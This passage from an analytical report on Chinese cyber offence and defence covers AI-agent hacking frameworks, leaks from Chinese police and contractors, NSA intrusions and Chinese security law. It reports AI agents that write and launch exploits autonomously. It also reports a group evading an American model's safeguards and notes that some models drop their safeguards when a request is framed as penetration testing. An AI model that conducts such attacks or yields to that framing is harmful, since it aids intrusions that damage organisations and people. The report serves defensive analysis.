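Hackers can also produce exploits faster. When a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw it repairs, but this used to take skilled work. In November Google reported finding a server on which AI agents did this for popular web applications, then wrote an exploit and ran it, all without human involvement. Notes on the server were in Russian and the operator seemed interested in French websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). The most automated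 example Google found is therefore not Chinese, although Google also has evidence that a group linked to China is building its own attack system.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a patch and hackers need 20 days to turn the patch into an exploit. The company is exposed for ten days. If AI reduces the hackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for 29. A company that takes seven days to install patches would previously have been safe from these exploits, but would now be exposed for six days.

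The published numbers are consistent with this but do not prove it. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That is only one month, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI or Chinese hackers. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. Some of that increase may come from investigators learning what to look for.

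Many AI-written exploits do not work. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security researchers still had to check each one.

### Who has the better models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The estimate covers how these models perform in tests, and Chinese state hackers may have access to better models that nobody outside China has tested.

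This gap matters less than it might seem for the attacks seen so far. Vapor Panda ran Artex mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI found that hackers using Artex preferred DeepSeek's Flash models, which are reasonably capable, cost little, and have no noticeable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. A better model adds little when an older flaw or an old password is enough to get into a network. It would probably help more with finding new flaws in well-tested software or staying hidden from a competent security team.

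Chinese hackers can also use American models. GTG-1002 did so by evading the safeguards, and others use stolen accounts. Amazon's decoy systems recorded Artex agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, hackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models and spent the stolen credit on finding more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon attributed the activity, with moderate confidence, to several groups linked to China. The practical gap between the models that Chinese and American hackers can use is therefore probably smaller than four to seven months, at least for work that an American provider fails to notice.

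Western defenders still have an advantage over hackers who use stolen accounts, because American developers have given selected defenders early access to models whose cyber abilities they restrict for other users. These defenders can use the models to find and repair flaws before hackers have anything as good. If the British estimate is right, they have roughly four to seven months before a comparable open-weight model appears, or less if hackers get into a restricted model.

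How much this helps depends on the people who run the networks. A cloud company can repair its own service for all its customers at once. But a seven-month head start would not have protected the telephone companies that left a known Cisco flaw unpatched for years. Finding flaws faster also creates more patches to install, and Western officials have warned that rushed repairs could themselves cause outages.

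China has a counterpart to the American programmes in the rival AI systems built by the security company 360. It is hard to say how they compare with the restricted American models, but they could strengthen both Chinese defence and offence. China's 2021 rules encourage, but do not require, firms to tell the government about flaws they find in other companies' products. If 360 reports flaws in Western products to the government, Chinese spies could learn about them well before the makers release a patch.

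### Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender

The argument that AI favours attackers rests largely on the consequences of failure. An attacker can let agents fail thousands of times and needs only one success, while a defender has to respond correctly to every serious attempt. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed login attempts in five days and lost little by them. Defenders also lose time on decisions that software cannot easily make for them. Roth observes that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour.

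This argument is persuasive for organisations that rely on people to respond, but weaker for those that have decided in advance what to do. CISA advises organisations to authorise named staff to isolate a system immediately, using steps approved and tested beforehand. A company could also let software block an account automatically, though this would sometimes lock out an innocent employee.

One advantage for defenders is that AI agents' activity is conspicuous. By default, Artex does not hide its activity, and its bursts of rapid, varied requests stand out in the logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about such tools in general, and its Irish counterpart expects them to interact with almost any decoy they encounter. Microsoft found that decoys reduced the attack traffic and allowed accurate detection. This is good evidence that a prepared defender can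 exploit the agents' lack of caution, although Microsoft sells decoy software.

Noise also makes Artex poorly suited to long, hidden spying like Salt Typhoon's. Hackers could use agents to get in and then continue by hand, but a defender who noticed the entry would already be looking for them. So far AI has given Chinese hackers more speed and reach, but there is little public evidence that it has made them harder to find.

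A second argument for the defender is that AI companies can detect hackers who use their models, as Anthropic did when it noticed GTG-1002, blocked its accounts and warned the victims. They cannot do this when hackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. The spread of DeepSeek among Artex users suggests that American companies will see a shrinking share of these attacks, even if their monitoring improves.

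In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist of Google argues that defenders must adopt AI agents themselves or risk falling behind. Google sells such products, but the reasoning is sound for tasks that must happen within minutes. It applies less to old routers, shared passwords and unnecessary internet connections, which an owner can remove without AI.

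On present evidence, AI helps attackers most against organisations that patch slowly and do not monitor their logs. It may well help defenders at large software companies, which can repair their own products, respond automatically and get the best models early. A country has both kinds of organisation, so AI is likely to widen the gap between its best and worst defended networks. This applies to China too, where criminals and American spies can use the same methods against neglected systems.

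The balance could change quickly. A Google analyst said in the autumn that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human control, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The server with the Russian notes does not contradict this, because it automated the writing and launching of exploits rather than a whole espionage operation. But on 16 November Google predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. It also expects the agents to become stealthier, which would make alarms triggered by bursts of activity less useful. Decoys would still work as long as the agents could not tell them from real systems.

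## Leaks from Chinese police databases and hacking contractors

So far, the evidence that China defends its networks badly has been Austin's figures for budgets and staffing and the judgement of the IISS. Leaks are more direct evidence, because each one shows that a particular Chinese organisation failed to protect its own data. Since 2022, large collections of files have leaked from the Shanghai police and three companies that work for the Chinese state, and possibly, in 2026, from a national supercomputing centre.

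### The Shanghai police database

On 30 June 2022 someone using the name ChinaDan offered 23 terabytes of data for sale on a hacking forum for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000. ChinaDan claimed the data came from the Shanghai police, covered a billion people and included billions of records of cases and calls to the police. A free sample contained 750,000 entries.

The sample was almost certainly genuine. Reporters tested it by contacting people listed in it. The *Wall Street Journal* called dozens, and all nine who picked up confirmed their details, according to Global Voices. AFP got confirmation from at least four of the more than a dozen people it contacted (Hong Kong Free Press, *Hacker claims to have stolen 1 billion Chinese citizens' data*, 2022). These checks were biased towards confirmation, because an invented telephone number usually has nobody to answer it. But CNN verified more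 than two dozen further entries and found police case records from 2001 to 2019 (Xiong, Ritchie and Gan, *Nearly one billion people in China had their personal data leaked*).

The figure of a billion people is less certain. Vinny Troia, who runs the security firm Shadowbyte, found the database around January 2022 and downloaded one of its main indexes, which appeared to cover nearly 970 million people. His copy, which he got months before the sale, supports the seller's claim. But *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*, which Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote for the Berlin think tank MERICS, reports many missing and obviously wrong entries in the sample, so the index may count some people more than once.

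The Shanghai police records were stored securely, but somebody had put a dashboard for managing them on a public web address without a password, security researchers told the *Wall Street Journal* in comments quoted by Slashdot's *China Police Database Was Left Open Online for Over a Year*. The dashboard stayed there from April 2021 until mid-June 2022. An earlier theory was that a programmer had published the database's login details by accident. TechRadar's *Hacked Shanghai police database didn't let users set a password* reports that the police were using an Alibaba cloud platform so outdated that it offered no way to set a password. Alibaba may deserve some blame for that, but the police could still have kept the dashboard off the public internet.

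In mid-June the company of Bob Diachenko, a researcher in Ukraine, saw that an intruder had copied and destroyed the data and left a ransom note. By 1 July the note had gone and the database was still open, now with only 7 gigabytes in it. Diachenko concluded that the owners had gone on using it, and wondered whether a junior developer had deleted the note before any manager saw it. This is worse than the original mistake of forgetting a dashboard, which any large organisation could make, because an organisation with working security does not keep using a database like this after a ransom demand.

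The Shanghai authorities did not answer CNN's questions, and censors removed discussion of the leak from the Chinese internet. The government evidently took the leak more seriously in private. IAPP's *Chinese authorities seek details on data breach affecting 1B citizens* (2022) reports that it asked Alibaba executives to explain what had happened. But it published no findings, so only outside researchers have explained the cause. By contrast, after Chinese hackers stole Microsoft's signing key, an American board published a long account of the company's mistakes, which other companies could learn from.

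In early 2026 Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, found another unprotected police system, a dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a city that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. It held records on almost 12,000 people, including Hofer, according to UNIAN's *Китай розгорнув небачену за масштабом мережу спостереження за іноземцями*, a Ukrainian summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Chinascope's *China's Shadow Net* describes the dashboard as a demonstration version that was not yet fully connected to live data. That makes it less important than Shanghai's system, but it still exposed real people's records.

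### i-Soon

In mid-February 2024 an anonymous user posted internal files on GitHub from i-Soon, a company that hacks for the Chinese police, the MSS and the PLA. Tech Newsday's *Leaked documents may show the inside of China's hacking strategy* (2024) puts the total at more than 500 documents. They included thousands of chat messages, sales material and screenshots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data leak reveals inner workings of Chinese state-linked hacking group* (2024). The leak did not include the data i-Soon had stolen from its victims, but many documents listed the extent of the company's access and the kinds of data it had found (Krebs on Security, *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace*, 2024).

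Analysts were cautious at first, and *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024), from SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLabs, called the files' authenticity undecided. These doubts soon faded. The French security firm HarfangLab pointed out that i-Soon employees had told the Associated Press about an investigation by the company and the police into how the files had leaked, which suggested that they were genuine. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) connected the files to Chinese hacking groups the firm was already tracking. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over the company's hacking.

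Most analysts suspect that a disgruntled employee leaked the i-Soon files, though others have suggested a rival contractor or a foreign intelligence service. Malwarebytes' *A first analysis of the i-Soon data leak* (2024) notes that the leaker had sorted the files into groups, including one of complaints about the company. Paganini's *Hacking firm I-Soon data leak revealed Chinese gov hacking capabilities* (2024) reports SentinelOne's finding that on 15 January, a month before the upload, someone registered an email address connected with the leak. The leaker therefore seems to have planned ahead, but an employee, a rival or an intelligence service could each have done so.

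If an employee leaked the files, the leak is poor evidence of how well i-Soon kept out hackers. It would show that the company gave someone with a grievance access to a wide range of files and did not notice when that person took them.

### What the i-Soon files show about Chinese hacking

The files are more useful as evidence about offence. GBHackers (2024) reports that i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. According to the American indictment, the company charged its state customers roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These prices are low for foreign government secrets. At the time, brokers were publicly offering $2 million for a single method of breaking into an iPhone.

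Low prices partly reflect competition. Dakota Cary, then at SentinelOne, told Krebs on Security that the government's requirements for targets drive "a competitive marketplace" of independent contractors. Easy targets probably also keep prices low, since i-Soon could not have made money at $55,000 if each ministry had taken a skilled team a year to hack. At these prices, even a provincial police bureau can afford to buy foreign intelligence.

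SentinelOne's analysts thought i-Soon had probably compromised at least 14 governments. They also named universities, NATO and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The analysts noted that employees complained about low pay, and HarfangLab describes one who disliked dealing with police customers and hoped for other work.

i-Soon's tools look ordinary. Its sales brochures offered programs for controlling other people's computers and phones, and a product for taking over Twitter accounts. Western spyware companies had sold similar tools for years, and companies tend to exaggerate in brochures. i-Soon was badly paid, had middling tools and was far from the best that China had, but it still got into foreign ministries. Its record supports Lin's argument that analysts should not rank hackers by their rarest techniques.

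China's reliance on many small, competing contractors may explain both the low prices and the leak. The state gets a lot of hacking cheaply this way, but each contractor holds secrets about the state's targets, has little money to spend on security, and cannot pay its employees well. The PLA's and MSS's own staff are presumably harder to tempt into leaking.

### Geedge Networks and Knownsec

Geedge Networks sells internet censorship systems and helps develop the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. On 11 September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages appeared online. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces the files to Geedge and the MESA Lab, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* (2025) puts the total closer to 600 gigabytes.

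Some of the files had leaked much earlier. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), journalists and human rights researchers had spent almost a year studying 100,000 documents that leaked in 2024. Several newsrooms worked on them with Amnesty International and the Tor Project, which develops software for evading censorship. The best reasons to trust the files are this collaborative work and the quantity of working code and daily logs, which would be very hard to forge.

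It is not publicly known whether an employee or an intruder took the files. Whoever took them could reach source code, emails and technical manuals, so Geedge seems to have done little to limit what one account could see. This failure is more surprising than i-Soon's because the Communist Party depends on the Great Firewall. It also fits the IISS's view that Beijing had put censorship ahead of network security.

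Knownsec is a more established security company, with more than 900 employees and an investment from Tencent. In November 2025, reports emerged that an unknown person had put more than 12,000 of its files on GitHub. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* describes lists of targets around the world and links between the company and the police ministry.

The Knownsec files are the hardest of the three sets to check because GitHub removed them or the uploader withdrew them before many people had made copies. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) relies on images of just 65 documents, though another firm, Resecurity, analysed the full set. KELA, an Israeli firm, still calls the leak "alleged". Xcitium's *Inside the Knownsec Leak* suggests that an insider or politically motivated hackers were responsible, but nobody has claimed responsibility. The newest files that Xcitium describes date from 2023,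 so the leak could equally have come from an old backup or a former employee's computer.

Some of the data Knownsec had collected is evidence of weak defences in other countries. Risky Business' *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* lists 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, three terabytes of call records from the South Korean telephone company LG Uplus and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road plans. Much of this apparently came from servers that their owners had left exposed, as the Shanghai police had done with theirs.

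### The Tianjin supercomputing centre

In February 2026 a seller offered what could be the largest set of data stolen from China so far. The seller, who later used the name FlamingChina, claimed to have 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which runs calculations for more than 6,000 clients, including weapons researchers.

Yee reported for CNN, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, that several experts thought samples of the data allegedly stolen from the supercomputing centre were genuine. Cary said they were exactly what he would expect such a centre to hold. In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, on the blog NetAskari, Hofer also judged the samples genuine, based on test reports, simulations and screenshots of the centre's file system. Hofer was one of CNN's experts, so the two articles are not independent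 confirmations.

The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of what the seller claimed to have. They included one test report marked *mimi*, the lowest of China's three grades of secrecy, so the samples don't support CNN's description of the stolen data as "highly classified".

NetAskari's *NSCC hack* records that the seller told Hofer the intrusion began with a compromised remote-access system and that copying the data took about six months. That would average around 55 terabytes a day, or five gigabits per second without a break. Cary explained that the hacker could have avoided notice by sending small amounts to many different servers, but a defender watching the total leaving the centre should still have seen the transfer. Hofer therefore suspected inside help. He also considered that the seller might have taken much less and exaggerated to raise the price, which seems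 at least as likely.

Chinese officials had not commented by April. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* quotes a security researcher who found the story very strange and had not seen the name FlamingChina before. Someone probably did get into the centre or obtain files from one of its users, but the 10-petabyte figure remains unproven.

Supercomputing centres in any country are hard to protect because thousands of outsiders need to log in and run their own programs. In November 2026, investigators in Japan were examining a suspected breach of Fugaku, the country's most powerful supercomputer. *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reports that intruders had installed unauthorised software and may have stolen the details of more than 4,000 users.

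### American losses of the same kind

Leaks like these don't show that China defends its systems worse than the United States, which has also had serious breaches. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Many held security clearances, and the records described their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service would probably find these records more valuable than the Shanghai database, although they covered far fewer people.

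American agencies have also lost hacking secrets. Edward Snowden copied a huge number of classified NSA documents before he left for Hong Kong in 2013. From August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for breaking into computers. The public still doesn't know how the group got them. North Korean hackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. In 2017, WikiLeaks published CIA hacking files, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them.

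All these organisations were more important than i-Soon and should have been much better protected. The closest Western match for i-Soon is Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its emails and code. A leak from a hacking contractor is therefore weak evidence about the country the contractor works in.

The Shanghai case is stronger evidence because anyone with a free account on the right website could find the database, whereas Snowden had authorised access and skilled hackers working for a state stole the personnel records. But Western organisations also leave databases exposed. Xiong and colleagues recall that in 2018 Troia found a Florida marketing company exposing records on hundreds of millions of American adults.

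Moldova is a closer comparison: it is far poorer than Shanghai but responded much better to a similar mistake. In October 2026 hackers got into its government systems through a logging service that was open to the internet without a password, and stole data on about a third of the population, according to *Moldova takes down 80+ public services after cyberattack* (2026). The government's own technicians noticed the data leaving, shut down 82 public services and removed the hackers, who then failed twice to get back in.

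To show that Chinese offices make such mistakes more often, we would need to know how many databases each country has and what share of them are exposed. Nobody has published those figures for comparable government systems. Xinhua's *China cracks down on personal data crimes, discloses typical cases* (2026) gives a police count of more than 40,000 cases of personal-data crime from 2020 to 2024, but that count can't fill the gap. It depends partly on how hard the police were looking and includes crimes such as selling accounts that people had registered willingly.

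Publicity distorts the comparison in both directions. It hides some Chinese failures, because American organisations often have a legal duty to tell the people whose data they lose, while the Shanghai leak became public only because someone tried to sell the data. But it also exposes others, because Western researchers are particularly interested in finding unprotected Chinese police systems. The first effect is probably larger, since a thief who wants to keep using the data has no reason to reveal the theft.

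### Whether large databases explain the large leaks

The size of a Chinese data leak is a poor guide to how badly the owner protected the data, because it also depends on how much data the owner held. Shanghai's police could lose a billion people's records only because they held records on people outside the city, which has about 25 million residents. Jyh-An Lee, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Fortune (2022) that organisations run more risk the more personal data they hold, and that he had expected a leak like this sooner or later.

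Whether central databases also make leaks more frequent depends on how many copies there are. Suppose that every database has a 1% chance of leaking in any year:

| Invented arrangement | Leaks expected | People affected by each leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 offices, each holding 10 million different people's records | One a year | 10 million |
| One central database of a billion people | One a century | One billion |
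| 100 offices, each holding a copy of all billion records | One a year | One billion |

Moving everything into one database makes leaks larger but rarer. They could become rarer still, because a government can guard one database better than a hundred, although the combined database would also attract better hackers. The danger comes from copying the combined data back out to many local offices.

China seems to be closer to the third arrangement than the second. The Shanghai police held nationwide data, and in Zhangjiakou a supplier's demonstration system combined travel, medical and camera records. Greg Walton, a Canadian researcher quoted by UNIAN, argues that every new surveillance platform adds another place where someone can misconfigure or copy the data. So Chinese police databases may well leak more often than American ones even if each database is equally well protected, because more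 offices hold more data. That would still be a weakness in national defence, but better firewalls alone would not fix it.

Some large leaks of Chinese data come from outside the state. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese data breach allegedly spills 8.7 billion records* describes an exposed collection that probably belonged to data brokers, who gather and sell personal information.

### Local offices and the best-guarded networks

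There is good evidence that some Chinese police offices protect sensitive data very badly. Hmaidi and Arcesati list earlier leaks from official databases, including one of the details of two million Communist Party members in Shanghai, so the 2022 case was not isolated. The contractors' leaks are good evidence of loose control over employees and internal files, but they do not show that Chinese contractors are easier for outsiders to hack than Western ones.

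There is almost no public evidence about the MSS's own networks, the PLA's command systems or the central government's classified computers, and no publicly known leak from them is comparable to Snowden's or the Shadow Brokers'. These systems may be much better protected than a city police force's, or separate from the internet altogether. Foreign intelligence services may also have been inside them for years and kept quiet. The CIA admitted in an internal review of its own 2017 loss that it might never have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them. Similarly, Cary thinks many of the governments interested in the Tianjin centre's data may already have it.

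## American intrusions into China and the defences China has built

The NSA is the most capable of the foreign services that may have been inside Chinese networks undetected, so its record is the hardest test of Chinese defences. Public knowledge of that record comes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 and from accusations by the Chinese government, which has its own reasons for making them.

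### Huawei and the other networks in the Snowden documents

By 2010 NSA hackers had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker, according to IEEE Spectrum. Huawei routed all employees' email through one central office, so the hackers could read a large share of the company's messages from January 2009 onwards, including those of its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei. They also copied a list of 1,400 customers and the secret source code of some products, according to Transcend Media Service's *Targeting Huawei*, a reprint of a *Der Spiegel* article.

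The NSA's operation against Huawei, called Shotgiant, was partly meant to find out whether the company had links to the PLA. Sanger and Perlroth, in *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*, describe another aim, which was to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that the agency could spy on the foreign networks that used it, and attack them if the president gave the order. American officials denied spying to give American companies a commercial advantage, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*.

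Snowden also said the NSA had hacked major Chinese telephone companies to read text messages, much as Salt Typhoon later did in the United States. South China Morning Post's *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details* reports that the NSA also targeted the network backbone at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, which owned more than 46,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. According to The Diplomat (2013), the agency hacked at least 63 computers and servers at Tsinghua on a single day in January 2013.

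The documents are good evidence because NSA staff wrote them for colleagues and did not expect Beijing to read them. The evidence is weaker for Snowden's broadest claim, cited by Austin, that since 2007 the agency had been hacking most Chinese government and private systems through Cisco routers. The published examples show access to some very important networks but to far less than a majority of systems, and they are more than a decade old.

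### Northwestern Polytechnical University

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does aviation and space research, much of it for the military. In June 2022 it announced that staff and students had received fraudulent emails. That September, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2022), they alleged that the unit had taken control of tens of thousands of network devices and stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data in recent years. In a second report that month, the hackers were also accused of getting into China's telecommunications infrastructure, according to Caixin Global (2022).

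In inversecos' *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia, pieced the method together from the Chinese reports. The hackers allegedly first used two zero-days in SunOS, an old operating system, to take over servers in countries near China. They routed the attack through 54 such machines and five proxies in 17 countries. After breaking into the university's own servers, they installed a program called SECONDDATE on its border routers. When somebody at the university opened a popular website, the program redirected their browser to an NSA server, which exploited a flaw in the browser to take over the computer.

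Another tool recorded administrators' passwords as they typed them. The hackers also had valid logins for the university's firewalls, one made by Cisco and another by the Chinese company Topsec.

The investigators gave three main reasons for blaming the NSA. Of the 41 tools they counted, 16 matched tools in the Shadow Brokers leak and another 23 were about 97% similar. About 98% of the attacks took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time, and none took place at weekends or on American holidays. One operator also ran a script without changing its settings, and the resulting error message contained a folder name that the investigators associated with the NSA.

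Outsiders could check little of this. The investigators published digital fingerprints of SECONDDATE, so other defenders can search for the same file, but they blanked out the last part of every internet address. Lau stresses that no independent source has verified the allegations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) reports that some researchers doubted the allegations because one of the tools was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier.

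This objection is reasonable, since anyone could have used the leaked tools and the NSA had good reason to retire them. The investigators say they had found the same tools in break-ins at the university before the leak, but they gave no details. The working hours are more persuasive, because a rival could hardly have kept to American office hours and holidays throughout a long operation, although the investigators could have made the figures up.

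The accounts give no clear starting date, so the dwell time cannot be calculated. SecurityWeek dates one attack to April 2022. A year after the first accusation, Chinese state television said investigators had found thousands of network devices across the country still infected with SECONDDATE or its derivatives, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing says it uncovered US National Security Agency operatives behind cyberattack*. If true, this is worse for China than the university case, because defenders had known about the program for at least a year. The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about the original accusation.

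### The National Time Service Center

The National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, generates the standard time on which China's telephone networks, banks, power grids and armed forces depend. On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of hacking it. Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) reported that the ministry's post gave no evidence, but China's national emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical analysis the same day. CNCERT's analysis gives this sequence:

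| Date | Alleged step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 to April 2023 | Attacks on more than ten employees' phones |
| September 2022 | Theft of an office computer's login details from a network administrator's phone |
| April to August 2023 | More than 80 remote logins to that computer, to explore the network |
| August 2023 to March 2024 | An early spying tool on the administrator's computer |
| March to April 2024 | Newer tools that could stay on the computer permanently |
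| May to July 2024 | Attacks on a firewall and a login server, and theft of data |

CNCERT says the phone attacks were part of Triangulation, a campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023. According to the personal blog malagis, the attack used four zero-days to infect iPhones through Apple's messaging service, without the owner doing anything. Kaspersky did not say who was behind the campaign. CNCERT does not explain how the login details got onto the administrator's phone.

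CNCERT arrived at 42 types of specialised cyber weapon by counting tools, add-on modules and malicious files together. Chinese state media emphasised this number, which appears in CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025). Of the three main tools, one stayed on the computer and loaded the others, one built an encrypted tunnel for the stolen data, and one ran the modules that stole it.

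The third tool closely resembles DanderSpritz, an NSA program that the Shadow Brokers published in 2017, and here too somebody else could have built on the leaked code. CNCERT dates the tool's modules from 2016 to 2018. Modules written before the leak would point more strongly to the NSA, but programmers can easily falsify such dates.

The claim of planned sabotage has the least support. According to CGTN, the hackers tried to plant the means to paralyse or destroy the centre's ground-based timing system. CNCERT says they meant to attack that system, but the steps it describes end at the firewall and the login server. CNCERT may have held back evidence, or investigators may have inferred the hackers' purpose from the target.

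CNCERT released addresses for some of the control servers, which other organisations can compare with their own records. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that neither China's allies nor private firms backed the accusation, whereas more than a dozen countries had signed the August 2025 advisory about Chinese hackers. The NSA said it "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations", as Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025) reported. The agency normally responds this way, so its reply is not evidence for or against the accusation.

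### What a late discovery says about Chinese defences

If CNCERT's account is true, the time centre's defences were poor. The last dated theft came about 15 months after the first remote logins, nearly four times the median for Mandiant's espionage cases. For more than seven months, the hackers had to switch off the antivirus software on a network administrator's computer every time they started their tool. The software recorded this, but apparently nobody acted on it. The theft also continued for a year after Kaspersky publicly reported the phone attacks.

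Chinese officials say state security staff guided the centre's investigation and clean-up. That suggests the centre did not find the hackers itself, though nobody has published how or when they were found. Most of the American telephone companies also seem to have needed the government's help to find their hackers.

The same account shows CNCERT's considerable forensic skill. It reconstructed more than two years of activity by hackers who wiped their traces after each session and protected the stolen data with four layers of encryption. Lau was impressed by how Chinese investigators analysed operators' habits across large amounts of data, which she says is not standard practice in the West.

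Some Chinese researchers could detect NSA intrusions by 2013. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) reports that Pangu Lab, a Chinese research group, noticed one that year, mapped it with the help of the Shadow Brokers' files and published its findings in 2022. The hackers had more than 287 targets in 45 countries. Antiy, which had been monitoring NSA malware since at least 2013, also found machines in China communicating with the agency's servers. Chinese defenders may therefore have noticed an intrusion years before they published a report on it.

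But the Chinese investigators often had help. Pangu Lab and the university's investigators relied on the Shadow Brokers leak, and Kaspersky had exposed the phone attacks before CNCERT described them. Antiy admits to "a huge gap in capacities, resources and some other areas" between its analysts and American intelligence. It said this while defending its work against SentinelOne, so it had little reason to concede the gap unless it was real, but the admission also makes its achievements look greater.

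Politics affects which cases become public. The time-centre accusation came two months after the allied advisory. SentinelOne found that after mid-2023 China stopped offering technical support for its accusations. In July 2023, for instance, state media said that the United States had hacked earthquake sensors in Wuhan, and cited a report that nobody had published by February 2024. CNCERT's analysis is much better supported. In April 2025 China also named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacking Huawei and critical infrastructure, according to Fidelity's *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

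The accusations are evidence of weak Chinese defences only if they are true. The NSA probably did hack both institutions, because they are obvious intelligence targets and the admission embarrasses China, but the details are much less certain. Neither is a ministry or a military command, and Chinese investigators would have strong reasons to keep quiet if they found the NSA in one of those.

### The rules for Chinese networks

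Since the Snowden leaks, China has built a large body of law on network security. Its basic layer is the graded protection scheme, which predates the leaks. The Cybersecurity Law made the scheme a general legal duty in 2017. The owner of a network rates it from one to five according to how much harm damage to it would do to individuals, public order or national security. Owners of networks at level two and above must register with the police. At level three, they must also have a licensed firm test the network every year. The current standards, from 2019, cover cloud services and industrial control systems as well as ordinary networks.

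The scheme makes owners identify their systems and put basic controls on them, such as separate accounts, logs and access limits. These controls would stop many criminals. But a yearly inspection can miss a server that someone connects to the internet a week later, and owners can save money by classifying their systems at too low a level.

Since September 2021, stricter rules have applied to critical infrastructure, which includes energy, transport, water, finance, telecommunications and government services. Operators must have a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of people in key posts and test their systems at least once a year. They must also get a government review before buying products that could affect national security. In 2023 the regulator used such a review to stop operators buying chips from the American company Micron.

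A third set of rules, in force since November 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Critical infrastructure operators have one hour to report a serious incident to their regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours, and most other operators have four. Fast reports let the authorities warn other likely victims while an attack is still under way. In the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours, so reports due within days would have come too late.

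The deadline starts when the operator discovers the incident, so it doesn't help against an intruder nobody has noticed. It could discourage some operators from looking closely. Meeting it also takes up staff time in the first hour, when the same people should be isolating systems.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raises the maximum fine for the worst failures, such as a very large data leak, tenfold to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). That may persuade a medium-sized company to spend more on security. But it is a small sum for a state bank, and a fine means little to a police bureau funded by the state that fines it.

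Every year since 2016 the police ministry has also tested some defences directly, by running exercises in which teams of hackers attack the real networks of ministries and large companies. This is probably the most useful measure of all, because the defenders face people who are trying to get in. The ministry does not publish the results, which would be the best available evidence on Chinese defences.

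### Why the Great Firewall does not keep hackers out

The Great Firewall is a censorship system, although foreigners sometimes assume that it also protects Chinese networks from attack. It checks the addresses and website names in cross-border traffic against lists of forbidden ones and breaks the connection when it finds a match. This works against a news site that wants many Chinese readers, because the site has to use a known name or address, but an attacker can use one that isn't on the lists.

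An intruder can attack from servers that the Great Firewall does not block. In the university case, the hackers allegedly used ordinary servers at foreign companies and universities, about 70% of them in neighbouring countries. In the time-centre case, they rented servers in the United States, Europe and Asia and encrypted their traffic. Blocking every unfamiliar foreign server would cut off much of China's trade and research. The Great Firewall can block a hostile server once somebody has identified it, and its records may help investigators afterwards, but neither would stop a careful hacker from getting in the first time.

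### Whether the rules have worked

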